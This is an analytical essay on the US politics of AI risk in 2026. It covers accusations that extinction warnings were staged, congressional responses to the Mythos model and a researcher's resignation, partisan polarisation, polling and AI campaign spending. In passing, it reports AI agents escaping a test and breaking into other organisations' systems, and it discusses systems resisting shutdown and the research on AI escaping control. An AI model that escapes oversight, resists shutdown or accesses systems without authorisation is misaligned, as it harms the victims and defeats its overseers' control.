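*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes the reasons Sacks and his allies gave. Sacks had spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast suggested that the reaction to the resignation was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season and to open-source AI's growing threat to the leading labs. Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies.

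There is no direct evidence that anyone arranged Coxon's resignation, though a defender of the charge can rightly say that conspirators rarely leave records. The network does exist. Safety groups have rich donors, some of them fund candidates, and an election was two months away. But all of this would also be true if Coxon had acted alone, and means and motive are common in politics. His opponents had both, including a campaign fund of more than $100 million.

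Several facts suggest that Coxon's warning was not marketing. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in his resignation post. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI, his previous employer, because he owned equity in it, but a warning that the whole industry might kill everyone is unlikely to raise the price of OpenAI's shares. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Anthropic would probably not have asked a senior employee to say that if it had wanted to look like the responsible choice before its share sale in November.

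Campaigners may still have advised Coxon on timing, and well-funded groups certainly spread his message. But campaigners also arrange press conferences for people with real injuries, so coordination does not make a warning dishonest. To show that the alarm was staged in a way that discredits it, Sacks would need evidence that the people giving the warning did not believe it.

The history of the belief makes that unlikely. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* points out that the fear of extinction belongs to a set of beliefs much older than large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. People were discussing versions of it on mailing lists in 1997, so nobody could have invented it for the 2026 elections.

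### Sceptics of the risk itself

The sceptics' case is also helped by how long people have believed in the danger. Talking Points Memo observes that people who were certain of it before the present systems existed did not get their certainty from studying those systems. Some people do foresee what is coming, but others interpret whatever happens to fit what they already believe.

The accusations so far concern motives and effects, but sceptics of the risk argue that the danger itself is unreal or badly overstated. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, makes this case in *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025). He thinks that AGI is too vague a concept to guide policy, that a machine does not acquire aims of its own just by becoming more capable, and that intelligence alone does not give a machine power over the physical world. He wants governments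 to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

His point about physical power deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a hostile AI would still depend on power stations and chip factories that people run. That protection will shrink if people hand more of this work to machines. The vagueness of "AGI" matters less for loss of control, which officials can define as people trying to stop a system and failing. As for AI systems' aims, the OpenAI agents' attack in July 2026 showed that systems can do serious harm nobody intended, but not that a system could defeat every human effort to stop it.

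Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how well academic writers support the claim that AI could escape human control. They reviewed 81 relevant peer-reviewed papers from a September 2024 search of two large scholarly databases. They describe "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", speculative calculations of tipping points, and a tendency to define dangerous AI by consciousness or self-awareness, which nobody knows how to measure. Few of the papers discussed the companies, infrastructure and institutions that would be needed for AI to escape human control.

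This finding is damaging to those 81 papers, but it is weaker evidence against the best arguments for the risk, because much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and other work outside the databases, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge. The argument that people could lose control of AI also doesn't require a conscious machine. A system that resists shutdown so that it can finish its task is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. Bareis and colleagues are also unconvincing when they credit ties between Peter Thiel, Andreessen and J. D. Vance with moving existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. Andreessen wrote a manifesto against this kind of caution, and Vance dismissed the subject at the Paris summit.

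### Why a profitable warning can still be true

A company that sells flood barriers profits when people fear floods, but its sales don't affect whether the river rises. A motive is relevant only to how much we should trust the person giving the warning. If a firm would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger were real, because it profits either way, its warning is not evidence, and listeners should return to what they believed before hearing it. The warning would count against the danger only if the firm were more likely to give it when there was nothing to fear, and none of these critics has shown that. Similarly, Sacks's support for a campaign against regulation is a reason to check his claims, not to assume that they are false.

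The charge that AI firms use the fear to capture regulation holds only against particular clauses. Firms try to shape rules in their own favour, and Congress should read any bill from a lab with that in mind, but the fear is older than the labs and the industry is too divided for it to be a common strategy. The charge that the fear is a distraction fails for public worry, which Hoes and Gilardi tested. It is unresolved for legislative time, and is most plausible where a bill would trade away protections that people already have. There is little evidence that the fear is staged beyond timing and money. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe depends on the machines and the people who run them, and the best evidence comes from tests, incidents and people who lose something by speaking out.

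## Shocks, insider warnings and party conflict in 2026

Three events in 2026 drew American politicians' attention to the dangers of AI. In April, Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model but declined to release it widely because it was so good at finding security flaws. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's systems. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Only the break-in was an actual attack, but the resignation drew the loudest response from Congress, and within a week the parties were quarrelling over it.

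### Can a warning do the work of a disaster?

John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event", used it loosely to mean a crisis, a powerful symbol, or something that happened to a policymaker personally. Thomas Birkland needed a definition he could measure to compare earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition. A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm affects or could affect a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously". Birkland called these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which of them will change the agenda.

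A warning can meet most of this definition, since it can come suddenly, reach everybody on the same day, and point to a future harm. The September warning fits less well because warnings about AI were no longer rare by 2026, and extinction would not be concentrated in a particular community. The definition also leaves out whether legislators can dispute the harm. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, nobody in Congress could deny that there was oil on the Alaskan coast, and the spill ended a long deadlock over what became the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. A warning conveys only what somebody believes, and legislators can answer that the person is mistaken.

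DeLeo and colleagues report that windows for new policy tend to open as experience of a problem builds up, and seldom because of a single event. They also found that COVID-19 did not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic and this one spread over months and across the world. It still had a profound effect on what Congress and the *New York Times* discussed. In some outbreaks, indicators such as case counts accumulate so fast that they have the effect of a sudden shock. A run of bad news about AI could therefore have the same effect, even if no single item was a disaster.

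### Congress before the alarms

An amateur audit that cost a few hundred dollars roughly shows where members of Congress stood on AI before the events of 2026. Its author used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for every member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how worried they were about existential risk, and how far they saw AI as a contest with China. For existential risk, the author told GPT-4o to look for members who thought AI endangered humanity, not only the United States. On the China scale, members who never mentioned China scored 0, those who gave it as one reason among several scored 50, and those who gave no other reason scored 100. The author then plotted the scores against each member's position on a left-right scale.

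About 20 members of Congress, fewer than one in 25, seemed to take AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial quotation about AI from another 151, more than a quarter of Congress. The 21 members named as taking AGI seriously were ten Republicans, ten Democrats and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. The parties were equally aware of the issue but differed in what worried them. Seven of the 21, six of them Republicans, cared mainly about losing a race with China. Most of the members who scored highest on existential risk were Democrats.

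The audit could find only what members had said in public, so a member who had read widely and kept quiet would count as having no view. The author spot-checked some scores and found them reasonable but noisy. Nobody compared them with human coding on a test set, as Chueri and Törnberg did for parliamentary speeches. Some entries on the list look generous. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is listed for saying that AI would probably be among the most consequential technologies of the century, but someone who thought AGI impossible could say the same. Dan Crenshaw of Texas is listed largely because he recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on extinction from AI. The true number could easily be 10 or 40, but either would be a small minority of the 535 members.

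### April: the Mythos alarm

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. The company said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% were still unrepaired at the time.

Financial officials were the first to respond. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell held an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They wanted to make sure the banks were protecting themselves against Mythos and whatever came after it. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that the fear that an attack could stop banks from sending money helped draw Bessent into AI policy.

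Nine days later, a House subcommittee held a round table with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes members raising many worries, including chatbots that handle government secrets, fake pornography, energy use, and a model that might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill. Many members were also anxious about Mythos. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether any panelist thought that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible guardrails.

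In May, Anthropic executives demonstrated Mythos live to a House panel. A committee aide told GovExec (2026) that the demonstration had reinforced how urgently federal agencies needed the most advanced American models to find and fix flaws before criminals or foreign governments could exploit them. This is a sensible response to a cybersecurity problem, but someone worried about losing control of such models might have drawn the opposite lesson.

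The fullest response from Congress that spring was a letter of 13 May to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, signed by 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats from the House (Rep. Latta's office, 2026). They asked for a plan to deal with a flood of newly discovered flaws, early access to the models for trusted defenders, and a process for spotting sudden jumps in what models can do, including help with biological or nuclear weapons and with AI research itself. They also asked for a staff briefing within 30 days. The item on AI research is close to the specialists' concern about AI that improves itself, but the signers did not write about extinction or loss of control. The letter is good evidence that framing AI risk as a cybersecurity problem could attract members of both parties in about equal numbers.

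Despite the alarm, members of Congress responded with scepticism and caution when the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*.

### July: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three other organisations, in incidents dating back to April.

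The July attack fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than anything else that year, because it was sudden and harmed a named victim. In August, members of Congress mostly treated it as something to investigate. On 3 August, a House cybersecurity committee asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing (Reuters, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI's AI agent security breach*, 2026). About a week later, 51 House Democrats signed letters pressing OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents had got out (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In the letter to Anthropic, which Rep. Casar's office posted, they also asked for hearings, a full investigation into the company's "culpability" and federal guardrails to prevent a repeat.

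### September: a resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In the reply that backed Coxon, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. This is one expert's judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against. But Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, as did Samuel Marks, who wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years".

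Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote that Washington needed to "wake up and take this seriously" (Reuters, 2026, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*). Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked about red lines at the June 2025 hearing, was more cautious and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

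Senator Ruben Gallego, another Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Ted Lieu and Bill Foster, two Democrats with technical backgrounds, were already pushing for one in the House. That committee would be able to compel testimony, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In the Senate, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. People familiar with the talks said that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the reason. Sanders invited colleagues from both parties to a closed briefing with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the July attack.

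The people who control the timetable did much less. The House had four sitting days left before the election. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, planned to use the following week for a bill on data centres and gave no sign of wanting anything broader. Many Democrats talked about AI as work for 2027, when they hoped to be in the majority. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not yet decided about the select committee, and some members privately disliked the idea because it would take business from their own committees.

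One senior Democrat, the party's highest-ranking member on a committee, said anonymously of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The same member still supported a select committee, because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to spend time learning about AI when another panel could do it. A count of the select committee's supporters would therefore overstate how many of them feared extinction.

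### Why September moved more members than July

Fifty-one House Democrats signed letters in August asking two companies to explain themselves, and the "dozens" who spoke up in September may not have been many more. The bigger change was that senators and Republicans joined in, and people started to propose laws and a new committee.

Research on focusing events suggests that the September reaction depended on earlier events. By the time Coxon resigned, members had seen Mythos, the July attack and Anthropic's own disclosures. In the preceding days, OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap towards AGI, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On the day Coxon resigned,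 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry is the best evidence that these events had a cumulative effect, with the resignation reviving interest in the break-in and the break-in making the resignation harder to dismiss. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported on 10 September that Hawley, who chaired a homeland security subcommittee, had opened an investigation. He sent Altman 16 questions nearly two months after the break-in and two days after the resignation. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) described how he called OpenAI's decisions "reckless" and used the new warnings about extinction to strengthen his case. Other senators from both parties sent OpenAI their own questions about the attack that week,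 according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026).

Coxon probably made his warning more believable by giving up his shares. But another insider, William Saunders, had testified at one of the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 after leaving OpenAI, and no comparable wave of concern followed. Hubinger's estimate also spread widely, although he had kept his job. Because Hubinger, a current head of research, had publicly agreed with Coxon, people could not easily dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

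The approaching election explains who spoke and what they promised better than it explains the timing. Attacking Republicans for inaction was useful to Democrats eight weeks before voters chose a new Congress, and Joe Morelle of New York said that Republicans "should be ashamed". An electoral motive fits the heavy Democratic majority among those who called for action and the many promises for 2027, but it fits Luna and Cruz less well, since their own party was in charge. The election was also only three months away in early August, when the reaction was narrower. It may matter as much that Congress is usually away from Washington in August.

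The media's role is harder to judge. A young researcher who quits and says that everyone might die makes an easy story, whereas the July attack took some technical explanation. A proper test would resemble DeLeo and colleagues' study of epidemics, which compared mentions in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* with the number of cases. A jump in AI coverage on 8 September, followed by more attention from members of Congress, would suggest that media supply was important. If members had already been raising loss of control increasingly often since April, accumulation would be the more likely explanation. Hawley's use of both events favours accumulation for now, with the resignation as the trigger.

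Another reason is that existing congressional committees covered only one of the two events. A break-in is a crime against a company, and the committees that handle cybersecurity have standard responses, such as asking for a briefing, sending questions or holding a hearing. No committee is responsible for human extinction, so members who wanted to respond to Coxon had to propose something new, and new proposals are more conspicuous than letters.

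### Trump, Vance and the Republicans who disagreed

President Trump had already dismissed the risk of extinction on 10 September. After Dario Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown over the weekend, Trump responded with a series of posts on 14 September. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He suggested that the people who wanted guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he also considers a hoax, and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

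He also said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. That is hard to reconcile with his other claims, because stopping Anthropic would have been unnecessary if AI posed no danger. His administration had taken some steps, including an order on AI oversight in June and a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release.

Basu observes that Trump described a complicated debate in the language he uses about his political enemies. He accused Democrats of stoking the panic and listed it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. The same day, he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia during Huang's on-stage interview in Los Angeles and told an audience of thousands that "the robots will not be taking over". Republican members of Congress who expressed fear of AI could now be seen as disloyal.

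Vice President J. D. Vance objected on different grounds, mainly that he distrusted the companies' motives. In a clip posted by Rupar (2026), he said he felt "a little bit weird" about frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", and compared it to "a bit of a trojan horse". *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reported that he also opposed slowing AI down and said Americans should not be scared. If something terrible happened, a politician who had only questioned the companies' motives could support strict rules that the companies had not written, without having to retract a claim that there was no danger. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026), a sceptical commentary, called this half-sceptical stance a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump.

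The rest of the administration was divided. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which relays reporting by *The Atlantic*, lists Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, as open to regulation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as wanting the government to stay out of the way. Such second-hand accounts of officials' views deserve some caution. Bessent had worried about AI's threat to the banks since April, but was apparently willing to consider only rules that would not slow American companies down. On the day that Coxon resigned, he said, "We can't pause", because the Chinese would not.

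Some Republicans called for action on AI before Trump had taken a position, so they were not defying him. Luna asked for a special session on 9 September, and Cruz had spoken on television about regulating "catastrophic risks" by the 11th, but Trump's posts came on the 14th. Luna and Cruz were disagreeing with a House speaker who had done nothing. What Republicans did after Trump's posts is better evidence of whether they would break with him. The next day, members of both parties raised their anxieties about AI with Bessent at a House hearing (Williams, 2026, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*). On 30 September, Hawley held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", which Altman declined to attend. Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for the damage their systems do, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". The senators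 split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Hawley clearly did not drop the subject when the president called it a hoax. But he had been attacking technology companies for years, so his case is poor evidence of what an ordinary Republican would do. A member of Congress could also raise his question about liability without mentioning extinction.

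### Will AI go the way of climate change?

Trump's comparison with climate change raises the possibility that belief in catastrophic AI risk will come to divide Americans by party. The parties were once closer on climate change. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised during his 1988 campaign to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In Gallup's polls of the late 1990s, nearly half of both Republicans and Democrats said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did.

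Researchers disagree about the cause. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap emphasised conservative think tanks, which supplied sceptical publications and witnesses in the 1990s, when Congress was considering the Kyoto treaty on emissions. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage and put more weight on the politicians who appeared in it. Prominent Democrats often urged action on the climate in the news, and Republican voters seem to have become more sceptical partly in reaction. For AI, the first account implies watching for organised doubt, and the second implies watching which party's politicians become most associated with the issue.

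Party leaders have already taken opposing sides on AI, and they did so much faster than on climate. The partisan gap over climate widened over about a decade, whereas Trump called the AI danger a hoax six days after Coxon's post. The issue is also becoming associated with one party. Most of the members of Congress who called for action in September were Democrats or Sanders, and even before 2026 the members who worried most about existential risk leaned Democratic. If Merkley and Stecula are right, Sanders's prominence means that each speech he gives may make it a little harder for Republicans to agree with him.

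Organised doubt about AI risk is only partly present. Nvidia's chief executive has called the risks overblown, David Sacks has said that the alarm was staged, and opponents of regulation are well funded. But the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for government oversight, and so was Elon Musk. No group of oil companies asked Congress to slow down drilling in the 1990s. A Republican who wants to dismiss the danger has to explain why some of the people selling AI keep talking about it, which is why Trump and Vance both discussed the companies' motives.

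The right is also divided over regulating AI. Republicans who generally dislike regulation have a reason to doubt any danger that seems to require it, as they did with emissions. But many on the right distrust large technology companies, and some evangelical leaders had opposed uncontrollable machines long before September. Voters had not split by party, at least in the Gallup survey that Matsui quoted, though its question about safety rules did not mention extinction.

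AI could polarise voters more quickly than climate change did because claims about its dangers are harder to check. People can roughly check claims about the climate against more than a century of temperature records, but there is no comparable record of how close an AI system is to escaping human control. Voters therefore have to rely on people they trust, and many will take their cue from a party. How quickly they polarise will depend largely on how long politicians can keep concerns about AI and cybersecurity, which 19 House Republicans endorsed in May, separate from warnings of extinction, which Trump has called a hoax.

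Polarisation would not necessarily reduce the attention AI gets. DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings regularly reach the top of the American agenda but seldom change policy. On such a divisive issue, each side crowds out other accounts of the problem with its own. After an AI disaster, one party might blame the labs and the other China, and Congress could argue for months without passing anything. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that after an event groups often try to contain an issue as well as expand it, and Trump's posts are an unusually loud attempt at containment.

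### Did the attention last?

On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency" that demanded immediate action from Congress. The statement had no legal effect. Gioino (2026) explained in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can declare a national emergency under the relevant law, that no vote followed, and that Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI had not moved since September. In Copenhagen School terms, Sanders tried to securitise AI without the authority to do so, and his audience had not yet agreed.

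Sanders spoke about jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional wellbeing, but his ultimate concern was the future of humanity. He said that some people would call him an alarmist, but that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). His prepared remarks cited warnings from Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and company leaders including Amodei and Musk (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*). Curi thought he was preparing to make existential risk an issue in the 2028 presidential election.

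Sanders had talked about AI for more than a year before Coxon resigned, so his speech shows only that the most committed senator was still interested. The plans of politicians with other priorities are more informative. Democrats had won both chambers in November and would take over in January, when Sanders expected to chair a committee that can hold hearings. Jim Himes, who was due to lead the House Intelligence Committee, complained at the end of November that Republicans had shut his committee out of closed interviews with Huang, and he promised to pursue the matter in 2027 and beyond. The select committee could not be formed until the new Congress met. On the scale of uptake, Congress was still mostly at the level of remarks by individual politicians, though a standing body was under discussion.

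Three months is also too short to test Downs's prediction that alarm fades once people see what they would have to give up for a remedy. New incidents kept occurring, and by December attackers were increasingly targeting critical infrastructure, so members of Congress had new reasons to talk about AI that were unrelated to Coxon. A spring without new incidents in 2027 would be a better test of whether members still want the committee.

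## Voters, public concern and the 2026 US elections

The members of Congress who spoke about AI in September 2026 were eight weeks from an election. Politicians usually stay with an issue if they expect voters to reward them for it. Pollsters can test whether voters will by asking people what they think of AI, which measures concern, or by making them choose between AI and other issues, which measures salience. The results differ so much that people on opposite sides of the argument over AI can both cite accurate figures.

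### Worry without priority

Navigator Research, an American pollster aligned with progressives, used both methods in one survey (Boudreau, 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*). In September 2026, 51% of Americans viewed AI unfavourably and 42% favourably. But only 16% named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, while 60% named inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 38% healthcare.

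Fifty-one percent of respondents dislike AI and 16% call it a priority, so at least 35% dislike AI but want politicians to work on other things first. A senator who saw only the first figure would expect to gain votes by attacking AI, while one who saw only the second would leave the subject alone. Opinion on both questions had shifted considerably since December 2025, when 49% viewed AI favourably and 7% called it a priority.

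The wording of a poll question can change the answer as much as nine months of news. In an NBC News poll of more than 7,000 adults, 70% said they were more worried than excited about AI, including 77% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026). Far fewer, 51%, disliked AI in Navigator's poll, probably because someone can like a technology on balance and still worry about where it is going. In NBC's poll, 81% also thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. NBC released these figures two days before Coxon's resignation, so that week's warnings did not affect them.

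Results on salience also vary, mostly with how many answers people may give. Navigator's respondents could evidently choose several priorities, since the shares add up to well over 100%. Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports a stricter question, in which voters picked a first and a second issue from a list of sixteen. Only 1% put AI first and 4% put it in either place, compared with 29% and 46% for the cost of living. Part of the gap between 4% and 16% may also reflect a real rise over the summer.

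None of these questions mentioned catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reviews several earlier polls and puts concern about losing control of AI at a steady 60% or so. Other polls in the same review found that most people thought a catastrophe unlikely. The two findings are compatible, because people can worry about an event they don't expect to happen.

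AI is a low priority for Europeans as well as Americans. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which employs two of the paper's authors, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet 60% were concerned about what AI would do to human relationships and 57% about jobs, and only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity.

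Europeans may be calmer than Americans about AI at work, though the evidence is weak. Trippenbach and colleagues cite an EU survey in which more than 60% viewed AI and robots in the workplace positively, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans feared that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. The first question prompted people to think about useful machines and the second about mass unemployment, so the wording could explain much of the difference. In the EU survey, 84% also said that AI at work needed careful management.

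### Which messages move people?

If most people are worried about AI but few treat it as a priority, campaigners need to know what would make it a higher priority. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that talking about extinction will not, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. They also note that few people searched online for "AI extinction" even after the Center for AI Safety's statement and the Bletchley summit, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

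*The Day After*, the 1983 film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample because it affected both public opinion and policy. According to the paper, however, viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Nobody has comparable memories of an AI catastrophe.

The paper then tests the argument. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages in an online survey, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of fifteen rounds, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each message came up three or four times per person on average. A message picked as best and worst equally often scored zero. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything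 highly.

Jobs was the highest-scoring theme. Children came second, and the three messages on that theme did about equally well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest scores, and the remaining themes did worse. Mental health would have averaged zero without one unpopular message about an AI therapist, which lowered its score. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. It came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract exaggerates when it calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics".

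The survey is useful evidence about how messages compare, but it did not measure whether any message led people to act, such as by signing a petition or phoning a representative. The focus groups also give a reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely saw the risk to their own jobs as a political matter and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

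The result counts more against extinction messages than against messages about catastrophic risk in general. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen would also be a catastrophe, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did noticeably better than extinction messages, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The paper's theory also suggests that the ranking could change. If people respond to vivid examples, the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 should have made loss of control easier to imagine than it was nine months earlier.

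All four authors work for bodies that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, and the paper is openly about how to mobilise the public. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to find that such warnings fail with other people. But Seismic promotes the strategy that the results support.

Other evidence is more favorable to messages about catastrophe. Headlines about it raised concern in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, though that is easier than beating jobs and children in a forced choice. ControlAI and Coxon also got a response from many legislators by talking bluntly about extinction. Legislators' jobs include thinking about dangers to the whole country, so the best message for them may differ from the best one for voters.

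Candidates' advertisements in 2026 were a large but uncontrolled test of messages about technology companies. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for federal office or state governor with Democratic advertisements about holding these companies to account. It found only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Most of the new advertisements linked the companies and their data centres to the cost of living or to corruption, while some warned of AI's dangers. Tech Oversight argues that campaigns poll and test messages before paying to broadcast them, so more than 130 campaigns are unlikely to all be wrong. This is some evidence that the message works, but campaigns also copy one another, and Tech Oversight wants Democrats to keep attacking the industry.

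Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) gives contrary evidence. Just before the election, strategists from both parties told the *New York Post* that attacks on data centres were doing badly with voters. In the election, Democrats who led their advertising with the subject tended to do worse than those who did not. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, suggests that Democrats could not distinguish themselves on the issue because Republicans had also turned against data centres. Candidates in difficult seats may also have been more willing to try a new message. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because candidates were not randomly assigned to the message.

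### How much AI money was there?

Published totals for AI spending on the November elections range from $72.3 million to $250 million, mainly because they count different funds. Gage's figure, the lowest, covers what AI-focused super PACs (funds that may spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates) had reported spending for or against candidates by 6 November. Opponents of regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 seats, a figure from a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

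White used the largest total, $250 million, but it includes cryptocurrency firms. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million to those firms, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The totals for AI alone therefore nearly agree, and the remaining gap probably depends on which groups each tracker includes. Totals based on money raised are higher, since the largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and still had just over $20 million after the election. Estimates of what Leading the Future spent on a single candidate, Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, also vary, from $3.2 million in federal records to $4.8 million in the press.

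Supporters of tighter rules outspent opponents, which is surprising given how often people describe AI money as the industry's attempt to buy Congress. But much of the money on both sides went to a single Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Public First, the network that Anthropic helps to fund, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and did not clearly share Leading the Future's views.

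After that, the networks became more careful. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. On these figures, the November election was only a limited test of whether AI groups' spending can influence results.

### What the networks won and lost

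The table shows how the candidates of the two largest networks did in November, using Gage's results.

| Network | Candidates who won | Candidates who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat, Florida) and others in safe seats | Darline Graham (Republican, South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Republican, Montana), Laurie Buckhout (Republican, North Carolina) |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel (Democrat, Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Democrat, Ohio), Bob Brooks (Democrat, Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (Democrat, California), Pete Ricketts (Republican, Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Republicans, Texas), Rhett Marques (Republican, Alabama), Scott Singer (Republican, Florida) |

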